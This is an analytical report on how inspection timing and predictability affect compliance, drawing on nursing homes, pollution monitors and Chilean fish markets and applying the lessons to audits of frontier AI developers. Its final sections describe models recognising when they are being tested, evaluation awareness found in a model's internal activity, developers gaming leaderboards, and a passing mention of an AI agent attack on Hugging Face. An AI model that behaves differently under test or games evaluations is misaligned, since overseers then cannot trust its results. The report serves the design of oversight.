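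In this model too, a regulator that can commit does better with random inspections, because a company that hides a lapse can never count on having time to fix it. Voluntary reports also weaken the argument that regulators need to inspect on fixed dates to gather information, since the company tells them when something is wrong. But a company can only report lapses it knows about, and OpenAI says it did not know about its own in the Hugging Face attack.

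Doubts about the regulator can also build up slowly. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a company that doesn't know whether its inspector is fully functioning or short of capacity. Each period without an audit makes the company think a lack of capacity is more likely. After enough periods without one, it may start to violate the rules even if the inspector is fully functioning and trying as hard as it can.

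A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a company believes there is an 80 percent chance that the regulator is fully staffed and a 20 percent chance that it is understaffed. A fully staffed regulator has an 8 percent chance of auditing the company each month, and an understaffed one has a 2 percent chance. After 22 months without an audit, the company would consider the regulator about equally likely to be fully staffed or understaffed, and its estimate of the monthly chance of an audit would have fallen from 6.8 to 5 percent. A sanction of 20 times what the company saves each month by not complying would then only just deter it. Even a fully staffed regulator would leave a gap that long about one time in six.

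A clean audit reverses some of this damage by showing that the regulator can still act. Companies could also learn from audits of their competitors if the regulator published the dates. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that a regulator that oversees many companies can inspect a fixed share of them at random and publish the results, so that everyone can see the regulator is still active. They think this is much harder in industries with a few large companies, such as aircraft manufacturing.

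Frontier AI is such an industry, but publishing audit dates could still help. If six developers were each audited at random once a year on average, any given six-month period would have only a 5 percent chance of passing without an audit, so companies would soon notice if the regulator stopped. They would find it harder to tell if the regulator had halved the number of audits, because even at the full rate, about 15 percent of years would have three or fewer.

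Another solution is to have one body choose the dates and another carry out the inspections. In Germany, according to Wagner and Knoepfle, the European Central Bank or the national financial regulator schedules bank audits, and the Bundesbank, the country's central bank, carries them out. The scheduler then has no reason to skip an audit to save work. For AI developers, an independent body could draw the date at random and give it to the auditor shortly beforehand. But this would not be possible where the developer negotiates the date with its own auditor, as Illinois allows.

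### When failing an audit doesn't end the project

In Ball and Knoepfle's model, an agent who fails an inspection loses the project. In Lukyanov's model, a detected violation also ends the relationship, and Lukyanov notes that routine fines would need a different model. A frontier developer that fails an audit in Illinois, however, will continue operating and may have to pay up to $1 million for a first violation.

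With a sanction this small, the choice between random and fixed dates often makes little difference. Suppose a yearly audit always detects a violation under way that month, and the violation always leads to the maximum fine. Random timing would deter violations that save the developer less than about $80,000 a month, while a known date would deter those that save up to $1 million a month, but only in the month of the audit. Neither would deter a violation that saves more than $1 million a month.

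In Lazear's model, a larger sanction makes surprise more useful because random inspections start to deter violations all year. Varas and colleagues, however, expect that adding limited fines to their model would favour fixed dates. The results differ because an inspection in Lazear's model detects only current conduct, so even an enormous fine on a known date does not deter violations during the rest of the year. In Varas and colleagues' model, today's effort still affects quality at the next inspection, so with a fine, a fixed schedule can be enough to secure full effort. The regulator can then choose dates based on how much information an inspection would provide.

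The argument for randomly inspecting work that prevents breakdowns also weakens if a breakdown doesn't end the project. In Ball and Knoepfle's model, an agent can ignore a distant inspection because the project may collapse before then. OpenAI survived its agents' attack on Hugging Face and kept releasing models, so it could still expect later audits. Random checks of safeguards may still be better for such a developer, but mainly because it could fix a lapse before a scheduled check.

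A regulator with capped fines could instead threaten to restrict what the developer does next. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in employment, where an employer can pay only a limited bonus. Reviewing an employee partway through the job lets the employer use the rest of it as a reward or punishment, for example by setting an easier or harder target or by firing the employee. A review that comes too early reveals little about the employee's effort, but one that comes too late leaves little of the job to use this way. Choosing the review date at random can help with this trade-off.

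For an AI developer, the equivalent threat would be to restrict a model's sale until the developer fixed the problems the auditor found. If the developer replaces its models every year, an audit a month after release could put most of a model's sales at risk, but the auditor would have only a month of records on how the safeguards worked in use. By the eleventh month, the auditor would have much better records but only a few weeks of sales left to restrict.

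## How compliance rises before expected inspections and falls after them

Many regulators require unannounced inspections about once a year, so a company can guess roughly when the next one will come from the date of the last. If it complies mainly around that time, a practice known as window dressing, inspectors will see better conduct than the public usually gets. Regulators can seldom detect this, because they usually observe a company only when they inspect it. The best evidence comes from industries where someone other than the regulator keeps a continuous record, such as payrolls, deaths or satellite measurements.

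### Why unannounced inspections can still be predictable

Gandhi and colleagues studied nine American inspection programmes and plotted how the monthly chance of an inspection (the inspection hazard) changes with the time since the last one. The programmes cover nursing homes, New York City restaurants, mines, two kinds of subsidised housing, and makers of drugs, biological medicines, tobacco products, and food and cosmetics. In all nine, the time since the last inspection is a good predictor of whether another is coming soon.

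Inspections are much more predictable in some programmes than in others. For housing, drugs, and food and cosmetics, the chance of an inspection in a given month never rises above about 3 percent, so an owner who expected inspectors in any particular month would nearly always be wrong. For nursing homes, the chance is close to zero until about 35 weeks after the last inspection, then rises steeply to a far higher level. State agencies arrive without notice, but 74 percent of their inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one.

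The 15-month deadline for nursing home inspections makes part of this pattern unavoidable. But no rule stops the agencies from making more visits in the first 35 weeks. They probably see little point in returning to a home they have just inspected when other homes still need inspecting.

### What nursing homes do between inspections

Nursing homes must report every worker's daily hours to the federal government from their payroll systems. Gandhi and colleagues used these records for 2017 to 2019, together with patient assessments and Medicare death records for 2013 to 2019. They combined nine measures into an index of effort. Six are staffing hours per resident, such as total hours, registered nurses' hours and weekend hours. The other three are the use of contract workers, the share of residents who are not physically restrained, and the share who are not given antipsychotic drugs, which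 homes sometimes use to keep residents quiet. They weighted the measures by factor analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to measures that rise and fall together, on the assumption that these measures all reflect effort.

A nursing home's effort jumps during an inspection and stays somewhat high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may return to check that the home has fixed its violations. Effort is then flat until the chance of another inspection starts to rise, and climbs until that inspection takes place. Patients' chance of surviving the next four weeks follows the same pattern and is lowest in the middle of the cycle.

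As the next inspection approaches, a nursing home's effort rises on average by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation, measured against the home's normal week-to-week variation. That corresponds to roughly 0.8 percent fewer deaths, since an increase of one full standard deviation is associated with 5.4 percent lower mortality. This is a small change for each patient, but more than a million people live in American nursing homes.

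Homes did not seem to take in healthier patients when they expected inspectors, which could otherwise have explained why deaths followed the cycle. Gandhi and colleagues predicted each patient's survival from their health before admission, and the average prediction hardly changed over the cycle. Homes in states with shorter cycles increased their effort sooner, as they would if anticipating the inspection. For-profit homes responded more than non-profit ones. The pattern persisted when the researchers followed patients for up to a year, so the extra effort did more than postpone deaths by a few weeks.

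Homes could also be getting tip-offs about exact inspection dates, as newspapers have reported. But Gandhi and colleagues conclude that operators mostly respond to the general risk of an inspection. If so, stopping leaks would do little to reduce the rise and fall in compliance, because homes can tell from the calendar when an inspection is likely.

### What a model predicts for other schedules

Those results were all measured in homes under the current system. To estimate what would happen under other schedules, Gandhi and colleagues built a model and fitted it to the same data. Each week, a home in the model weighs the cost of more effort against the citations it would avoid if inspectors came. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, and changing effort quickly costs extra. The current week's effort counts for 75 percent of what an inspection reflects, and effort in all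 earlier weeks counts for 25 percent.

The table compares three schedules with the same number of inspections. Lives saved are relative to no inspections. Information measures how much the regulator knows about homes' current quality, from 0 percent with no inspections to 100 percent with perfect knowledge.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with a constant hazard | 978 | 54.8% |
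| Current practice | 886 | 56.3% |
| Fixed dates | 771 | 56.3% |

Random timing saves 10 percent more lives than current practice, about as many as 10 percent more inspections would save, but the regulator loses 2.7 percent of its information. Fixed dates save 12.9 percent fewer lives and provide almost no extra information.

Random timing produces more effort than predictable timing because each increase in the chance of an inspection adds less effort than the one before. Raising the weekly chance from zero to 2 percent adds more effort than raising it from 2 to 4 percent, so two weeks at 2 percent produce more total effort than one week at zero and one at 4 percent.

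The loss of information is small for two reasons. Nearly half of the variation in quality comes from lasting differences between homes, which a regulator learns over the years under any schedule. The rest is temporary, and half of any shift wears off in about 13 weeks, so midway through a yearly cycle the last inspection is already a poor guide to it. The loss could be larger for frontier AI developers, because a new model can suddenly put the last audit out of date.

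In the model, extra inspections also save more lives when their timing is random. Increasing the number of inspections by 25 percent saves another 247 lives a year with random timing, 226 with current timing and 202 with fixed dates. Gandhi and colleagues put the advantage of random over current timing at 50 percent, but the totals in their table imply about 9 percent.

The estimate of 92 extra lives from random timing has a narrow margin of error, from 88 to 96, which covers uncertainty about the model's parameters but not the chance that the model itself is wrong. The model assumes that homes would understand a constant hazard, which they have never faced, and respond to it in the way that suits them best. It also leaves out the violations that inspectors find and correct, so it probably understates the value of inspections in general. The data strongly support the claim that effort follows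 the hazard, but the 10 percent figure is much less certain.

### What changes while inspectors are present

Chen and Dillender looked more closely at the days around an inspection, using data from more than 15,000 nursing homes. Staffing peaked on the day before the inspection ended, when total staff hours were 5.9 percent above normal and nurses' hours were 8 percent above normal. Admissions fell by 9 percent, and temporary discharges rose by 4 percent, mostly because homes sent patients to hospital and later took them back. Having fewer patients improves a home's staffing ratio even if it hires nobody.

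Nearly all these changes disappeared the day after the inspection, and some staffing measures dropped slightly below normal. Vaccination rates fell over about two weeks, as new patients replaced those staff had vaccinated.

It is harder to tell how much of the increase came before the inspectors arrived, because the federal data have reliable end dates for inspections but not reliable start dates. Nurses' hours began to rise about ten days before an inspection ended, and the average inspection lasts just under five days, so some homes may have prepared in advance. But some inspections last much longer than average, which could produce the same pattern. Some of the extra staff were also probably there to show inspectors around and answer their questions, rather than to make the home look better staffed than usual.

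The inspection results were still useful for comparing homes. Chen and Dillender used the distance from patients' addresses to the nearest high-rated and low-rated homes to separate a home's effect on its patients from differences in the patients it attracts. Patients in homes with above-average inspection ratings had 90-day mortality 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent, lower. The ratings predicted mortality better among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection. Window dressing thus seems to raise most homes' scores but leave their ranking partly intact. That is less reassuring for an AI audit in Illinois, which must determine whether a developer has substantially complied, not how it ranks against its rivals.

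An improvement that lasts only as long as an inspection can still be real. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) studied visits to 1,984 hospitals by the Joint Commission, which accredits them. Of patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Adjusting for differences between patients reduces the gap to 0.12 percentage points, though the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice that. A gap of 0.12 points amounts to about 290 fewer deaths among the nearly 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points.

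These hospitals could not have planned for the inspection week as nursing homes can plan for their inspection season, because the visits come without warning every 18 to 36 months (Miller, *Under Scrutiny*). The improvement faded soon after inspectors left. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections or in the main safety measures that inspectors look at. They suggest that doctors and nurses were more careful when someone was watching. An auditor who measured only the checklist items would have missed both the improvement and its disappearance.

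A warning of a few hours or less may be enough to change what inspectors find. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied food inspections in Los Angeles County. Several food businesses often share a building, such as a hotel or food court, and an inspector sometimes visits more than one of them on the same day. The first business gets no warning, but the others may hear that an inspector is in the building. Makofske compared 1,913 businesses' results on those days with their results on days when each was the only one inspected there.

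When a business was the only one inspected that day, inspectors found 7.75 percent more violations, and 16.3 percent more of the most serious kind, than on days when they inspected several. Serious violations are rare, so this amounts to about one more in every 36 inspections. The effect of a warning is probably larger than these figures, because the first business inspected on a shared day had no warning. On a day with two inspections, half were still surprises. But an inspector with several kitchens to visit may also find fewer violations by spending less time in each, and the comparison can't fully separate this effect from that of cleaner kitchens.

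### Pollution on days without monitoring

Air monitoring in the United States comes closer to an experiment, because the timetable does not depend on how much a particular area pollutes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses local monitors to judge whether each county meets national limits on fine particles. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch, so running one daily cost about twice as much as running it every sixth day. The EPA let many sites run their monitors every sixth day and published the dates a year ahead.

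Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the other five days. From 2001 to 2013, pollution near 1,193 sites was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit. It was close to zero when pollution was far below the limit and the county was unlikely to exceed it.

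Several checks suggest that monitoring caused the gap between monitored and unmonitored days. Zou found no such gap around sites with daily monitors, or around monitors that ran on the six-day calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored, which eliminated the gap. Someone had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days without moving it to the other five.

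Local governments had a reason to do this as well as factories, because the EPA penalises areas rather than individual plants for missing the limits. Local agencies can issue air quality warnings that ask residents to drive less, and they were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and can more easily choose when to produce.

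Frequent monitoring seemed to reduce the problem. At sites monitored every third day, the average gap was under 0.3 percent, and Zou could not distinguish it from zero. A gap did appear at the sites in this group that were far from any daily monitor.

The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, reached a different result with data from 2014 to 2020 in its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). It found that pollution was about 9 percent higher when sites that sample every third day were off, and about 4 percent higher when daily sites were off, although daily sites are supposed to run all the time. The result for every-sixth-day sites, where Zou found the clearest gap, was inconclusive.

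Zou's evidence is stronger than the Inspector General's. The Inspector General's office compared days when a site's monitor was on with days when it was off, without controlling for season or location or excluding events such as wildfires. It also used modelled pollution levels based partly on ground-monitor readings, so the estimates may change simply because the local monitor is off. The office acknowledged many of these limits and said that its results did not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. The EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings.

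The site-by-site results are still a reason for concern. Pollution was significantly worse on days off at 151 of the 423 sites monitored intermittently and 22 of the 609 monitored daily. If the gaps were taken into account, 31 sites that had appeared to be under the legal limit would be over it.

In December 2024, the EPA stopped posting the schedule publicly, which makes it harder for factories to look up the dates. It now gives the schedule only to state and local agencies and others who need it. But if monitors keep running every third or sixth day, anyone who knows one past date can work out the rest. The agencies that still receive the schedule are also among those with a motive to use it. Continuous monitors would solve the problem more completely, and by 2025 they cost about $22,000 a year each, roughly half as much as filter monitors. The share of sites that ran intermittently fell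 from 58 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023.

### When the monitored party can switch off the monitor

Continuous monitoring works only if the monitor stays on. State and local agencies run the EPA's air monitors, and the rules generally let them miss up to a quarter of scheduled readings. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether the missing readings fell on days when the agencies expected bad air.

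One study began with a pollution monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed lanes to a nearby bridge for political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. The monitor was off for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment fault. But over seven years, the monitor's chance of producing a reading, which averaged 88 percent, fell by 28 percentage points on days when the city had issued a pollution alert.

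Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor was 64 percent more likely to show a suspicious pattern if its county was already breaking the limits. EPA officials suggested that agencies might simply be taking monitors down for maintenance to prepare for bad air. The researchers reply that the monitors then missed the peaks that the maintenance was supposed to prepare them for.

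EPA spot checks would be unlikely to catch this. In a 2024 review of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, officials examined about 20 readings in detail. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimated that the Bay Area agency would have submitted about 446,000 data points on fine particles alone in the three years such a review covers.

The state agencies could decide when measurement took place, so they did not need to predict an inspection. A developer in Illinois will have a similar power when it agrees the audit date with its own auditor. It could schedule the audit for a quiet month after a release, when its staff have time to spare and no new model is in testing. The audit could then make its compliance look better than it usually is, without any change to its safeguards.

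### Inspection campaigns in China

An inspection can have a temporary effect even if it isn't part of a regular cycle. In 2016 and 2017, China's central government sent teams of environmental inspectors to different parts of the country in turn. Karplus and Wu (2023) studied their effect on cities and coal power plants in *Dynamic responses of SO₂ pollution to China's environmental inspections*. Sulphur dioxide pollution fell while the teams were present and returned to its earlier level within about two months. During the visits, plants cut both emissions and electricity output. Afterwards they produced more electricity than before, which suggests that they had postponed some generation rather than become cleaner.

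Other studies of the campaign disagree. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found reductions in particles and carbon monoxide but no significant fall in sulphur dioxide. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* estimates that sulphur dioxide was slightly higher in the first month after the teams left but lower in the next four, the reverse of a quick rebound. Sulphur dioxide pollution was falling across China in these years, so each study's result depends heavily on what it assumes would have happened without the inspections. The plant data make the rebound plausible, but how quickly it came is uncertain.

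### Bans on advance notice

American law treats warning a company about a safety inspection as a crime. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, anyone who gives unauthorised notice of a workplace inspection can face a $1,000 fine, six months in prison or both. The federal workplace safety agency may authorise notice in four situations:

- There seems to be an imminent danger, and the employer could remove it sooner if warned.
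- The inspection has to take place outside business hours or needs special preparation.
- Notice is necessary to make sure that managers, workers' representatives or technical staff are there.
- The agency's local director decides that notice would make the inspection more thorough.

Except in an emergency or other unusual circumstances, the agency may give no more than 24 hours' notice.

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 is stricter, banning advance notice of any inspection that checks for violations or imminent danger, with the same criminal penalties. It allows notice only for visits by health officials who are gathering information or developing safety standards. This distinction fits the theory of random timing, in which surprise matters more for deterring violations than for gathering information.

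Even with these bans, operators can predict inspections that follow a regular cycle. The mine safety law requires at least four full inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, and Gandhi and colleagues found that inspection timing was predictable in nine programmes, including the one for mines. For mines that release large amounts of explosive gas, the law also requires spot inspections "at irregular intervals", which are harder to predict. These happen as often as every five working days at the mines that release the most gas.

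A ban also cannot stop a company from reacting once inspectors reach the gate. In 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's superintendent later pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included warning miners underground when inspectors were coming. An inspector can take a long time to get from the entrance to the miners, which leaves time to correct the airflow. As in the Los Angeles food courts, a short warning helps most with violations that people can fix quickly.

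The same would be true at an AI developer. In the minutes after an auditor arrived, staff could turn a monitoring system back on or withdraw someone's access to model weights, but they could not run a missing series of safety tests. A ban on advance notice would therefore matter more for security and monitoring than for model evaluations. It would also need exceptions like those for workplace inspections, because an auditor may be unable to examine anything without particular engineers or a secure computer. Such a ban would make little sense in Illinois as long as developers there arrange their own audits.

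### What a pre-audit rise would look like at an AI developer

No one has documented a frontier developer improving its safeguards for an audit and relaxing them afterwards. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because regular audits have barely begun and developers don't publish the daily records that would reveal the pattern.

| What happened elsewhere | Possible equivalent at an AI developer | Record that could reveal it |
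|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes added nurses' shifts during inspections | More staff review alerts about misuse or about the company's own AI agents | Number of alerts raised and reviewed each day |
| Nursing homes admitted fewer patients | The company postpones risky experiments until the auditor leaves | Dates and sizes of computing jobs |
| Nursing homes sent patients to hospital and took them back | The company withdraws an agent's access to sensitive systems and later restores it | Changes to access permissions |
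| Air monitors were off on polluted days | Monitoring stops during the riskiest work | Gaps in monitoring logs, compared with computing use |
| Chinese power plants produced more after inspectors left | Internal deployments bunch together just after an audit | Deployment dates |

A rise in compliance before an audit would not prove that a developer was improving only for the auditor's benefit, because the improvement might last. Suppose a developer normally reviews 60 percent of its monitoring alerts within a day, and the figure reaches 95 percent in the month of the audit. If it is still 90 percent six months later, the audit has prompted a lasting improvement. If it is back at 60 percent, the auditor saw a level of care that the company doesn't usually maintain. An auditor could tell these cases apart from the whole year's figures, but not from the current month's alone.

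Model releases complicate the comparison because developers test more and hold more safety meetings before a release whether or not an auditor is coming. An audit triggered by a release would therefore coincide with an increase in safety work that it did not cause. Researchers would need to compare releases with and without an audit, or study audits conducted between releases.

Researchers would also have few audits to study. If an auditor visited each of six developers once a year, there would be six audits a year, whereas Chen and Dillender had thousands of inspections. Suppose the share of alerts that a developer reviews within a day typically varies by 10 percentage points from week to week for reasons unrelated to audits. With six audits, the average rise in audit weeks would have to be about 8 points before researchers could be reasonably sure that it wasn't chance. After five years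 and 30 audits, they could detect a rise of about 4 points. Chen and Dillender found that total staff hours in nursing homes rose by 5.9 percent, so a similar rise at AI developers could go unnoticed for years.

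## How inspected firms and AI models adapt to a known test

Window dressing depends on knowing roughly when inspectors will come. A company can also learn how inspectors work, such as which records they read and which excuses they accept, and this helps it even when an inspection is a surprise. An AI model can itself react to a test, even if its developer neither knows nor intends it.

### Illegal fish sales in Chile

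Chile bans catching and selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish breed. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) describe an experiment they designed with the national fisheries service on enforcing the 2015 ban. Inspectors who found illegal hake could confiscate it and fine the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings.

Vendors in Chile's outdoor markets travel in groups, called circuits, which set up in different neighbourhoods on different days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 circuits to inspections and kept 23 as controls. In 39 of the inspected circuits, inspectors were to follow a regular schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9 am. In the other 44, the day varied from week to week. The researchers also randomised frequency, with 49 circuits due one visit a week and 34 due two.

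To measure illegal sales, 29 mystery shoppers tried to buy hake on about 900 visits during the month. They found hake on sale roughly three times as often as the inspectors, who recorded it at 11 percent of the stalls they checked. A regulator relying on its inspectors' records would have greatly overestimated compliance.

The share of stalls selling hake fell by 36 percentage points over the month even in the control circuits. The table shows how much further it fell in the inspected circuits, counting hake in any form.

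| Inspections | Extra change in stalls selling hake | 95 percent range | Difference between the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | −19.2 points | −38 to −1 | Significant (p = 0.036) |
| Predictable | −6.0 points | −22 to +10 | |
| Once a week | −16.2 points | −34 to +1 | Not significant (p = 0.28) |
| Twice a week | −7.0 points | −26 to +12 | |

Unpredictable inspections did significantly better than predictable ones, and better than no inspections. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak describe the more frequent visits as having backfired, but the gap between more and less frequent visits could easily be due to chance. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the same four estimates but doesn't test whether the two in each pair differ. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that unpredictable inspections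 work better than predictable ones, but weak evidence that more frequent inspections work worse.

Inspectors also made fewer visits than planned. Circuits due one visit a week got about 1.4 in the whole month, and those due two a week got about 4.1. Nearly a third of the circuits assigned to inspections have no visit on record, though inspectors may have failed to log some visits. Circuits on unpredictable schedules averaged 2.7 visits and those on predictable schedules 2.4, a gap that probably explains little of the difference in sales.

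Unpredictable schedules cost 10 percent more than predictable ones because the fisheries service had to keep staff on call, but they cost less per hake saved, at an estimated $4.51 compared with $13.11. Those figures are rough because the estimated effects behind them are very imprecise. A campaign asking consumers not to buy hake cost $4.98 per fish saved. The government chose to expand the campaign, which would need less revision than inspections, which would have to change as vendors found new ways around them.

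### What the vendors learned

Some vendors hid their hake and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed they had caught it legally in August. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were lenient about it, and many vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that their "frozen" fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were using one of these tactics. The shoppers found neither tactic in control markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one.

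These tactics made inspections look more effective than they were. In circuits with inspections but no consumer campaign, the share of stalls openly displaying fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points more than in the controls. Including hidden and frozen hake reduced this difference to 13 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The 2018 version reports that hidden sales were about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. But only about 3 percent of vendors in inspected circuits hid their hake, so that ratio is based on few cases.

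Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the pattern with a model in which each visit has two opposite effects. It makes vendors expect more visits, which deters them, but it also teaches them how to avoid a fine. If g is the profit from selling illegally, p the chance of a visit and F the fine, a vendor's average gain is

selling openly: g − p × F

selling secretly: g − p × (1 − h) × F − c

Here h is the chance that hiding the fish prevents a fine during a visit, and c is the cost of hiding it, such as lost customers. The chance h rises with each visit the vendor has had.

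Suppose a vendor makes a $50 profit by selling, hiding the sales costs $10 and the fine is $200. A vendor who expects a visit 30 percent of the time would lose $10 on average by selling openly, so one who knows no tricks stops selling. A vendor who has learned to avoid 70 percent of fines would still make $22 on average by selling secretly. Raising the chance of a visit to 50 percent would cut that to $10, and the chance would have to exceed two-thirds to stop this vendor.

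More frequent visits can therefore increase illegal sales for a while, because vendors learn faster. In the model, extra visits reduce sales again once vendors have learned all they can, which is consistent with evidence from other industries that more frequent inspections usually help. The experiment lasted less than a month, too short to observe this later decline, and the researchers had not specified their tests of the learning model in advance.

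### Changing the audit method

Okat (2016), in *Deterring fraud by looking away*, argues that every audit method has weaknesses, which people can learn to exploit if they face the same method many times. An auditor therefore deters more fraud by choosing its method at random. In extreme cases, it may gain by refusing to audit even when audits are free, because each audit gives the company a chance to learn the method's weaknesses.

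Suppose an auditor has three methods, each of which misses a different third of possible violations. A company that knows which method is coming can limit itself to violations that the method will not detect. If the auditor picks one of the three methods at random, any violation has a two-thirds chance of detection, and a sanction of 1.5 times the gain is enough to deter it if the sanction always follows detection. Random selection would not help if all three methods missed the same violations.

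Frequent audits make a method lose its effectiveness sooner. The next table shows the average number of audits that detect a violation each year, assuming the company always has one under way. The first audit has a 50 percent chance of detecting it, and each repetition of the same method is a fifth less likely to do so than the last.

| Year | One audit a year | Four audits a year |
|---|---|---|
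| 1 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

By the third year, four audits a year detect less than one audit a year, but only if the company can keep learning until the method hardly works. If the chance of detection never falls below 15 percent, four audits a year always detect more. Some checks have a high minimum chance of detection. For example, a company can't learn to hide its failure to publish a document that the law required.

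Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* reports research in which managers saw fraud as less risky when auditors seemed to be repeating last year's steps, and as more risky when auditors tried to anticipate what managers would do. But managers also expected to work harder at hiding any fraud from auditors who tried to anticipate them. These findings describe what managers perceived and expected, and they may act differently when real money is at stake.

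Companies can also learn from each other's audits. In Chile, 4 percent of vendors in uninspected markets near an inspected one hid or froze their hake. Illinois's published audit reports will make this easier because they must describe the auditor's method. If one firm audits six developers the same way every year, a developer could read six descriptions of that method a year. Auditors could limit this by publishing their general method but keeping confidential which records and questions they will choose next.

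### Cars that recognised a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015, the EPA accused the company of installing software that recognised an official laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Changing the test date would have made little difference, because the software recognised the test itself. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

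Volkswagen's diesel cars would have passed the emissions test on any day of the year because their software responded to the test conditions, which were always the same. The gap between test and road emissions came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads. The researchers did not have to surprise the company, because the software did not treat ordinary driving as a test.

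Volkswagen designed its software to detect emissions tests and reduce emissions during them. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it, so an auditor who finds that a model behaves differently in tests and in real use has not necessarily found misconduct. But developers can also deliberately improve their results by training a model for a particular test or choosing which results to publish.

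### How developers can improve a score

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that developers use in their marketing. The site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. The paper identifies 27 private versions that Meta tested in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models.

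"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment in which researchers entered two identical copies of one model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably luck. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model.

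The gain from luck grows with the number of attempts. If 27 identical models each had a 95 percent chance of scoring within 21 points of their true level, the best would score about 21 points above its true level on average. Meta's versions were probably not identical, and Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Testing several candidates before a release can be a sensible way to choose between them, but it is a problem to publish the best score as if it were the only one.

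Training for the test can have a larger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, so they have an interest in the result. However, the test with identical models is easy for others to repeat.

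Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so it is not a safety test. In a safety test, a developer may even want its model to score low, for instance when the test measures how much the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Selective reporting works equally well for lowering a score, since a developer could run the test ten times with slightly different settings and publish the run in which the model seemed least capable.

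Surprise visits would not solve this problem, because the developer chooses which results to report long before an auditor arrives. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score and stop developers from withdrawing any. An auditor could similarly ask for a list of every safety test a developer has run, including abandoned ones, and check it against computing logs for omissions. The auditor should also confirm that the developer tested the version it sells. Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the version it ranked publicly was the one available to customers.

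### Models that can tell when they are in a test

Even an honest developer may get misleading results if its model recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using a collection of 413 test and 333 real transcripts of conversations and coding sessions. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

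The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. If the trend continues, models will recognise tests more easily unless the tests also improve.

These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. During an ordinary task, a model might never consider whether it is being tested, or might consider it and behave no differently. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's actual traffic. The result also depended partly on which model had written the transcripts, which should have made no difference. In one of the study's experiments, this accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed.

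*Evaluation Awareness* summarises how Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test when no one had asked it about one. According to the system card, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's testing, researchers examined the model's internal activity and found such signs in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

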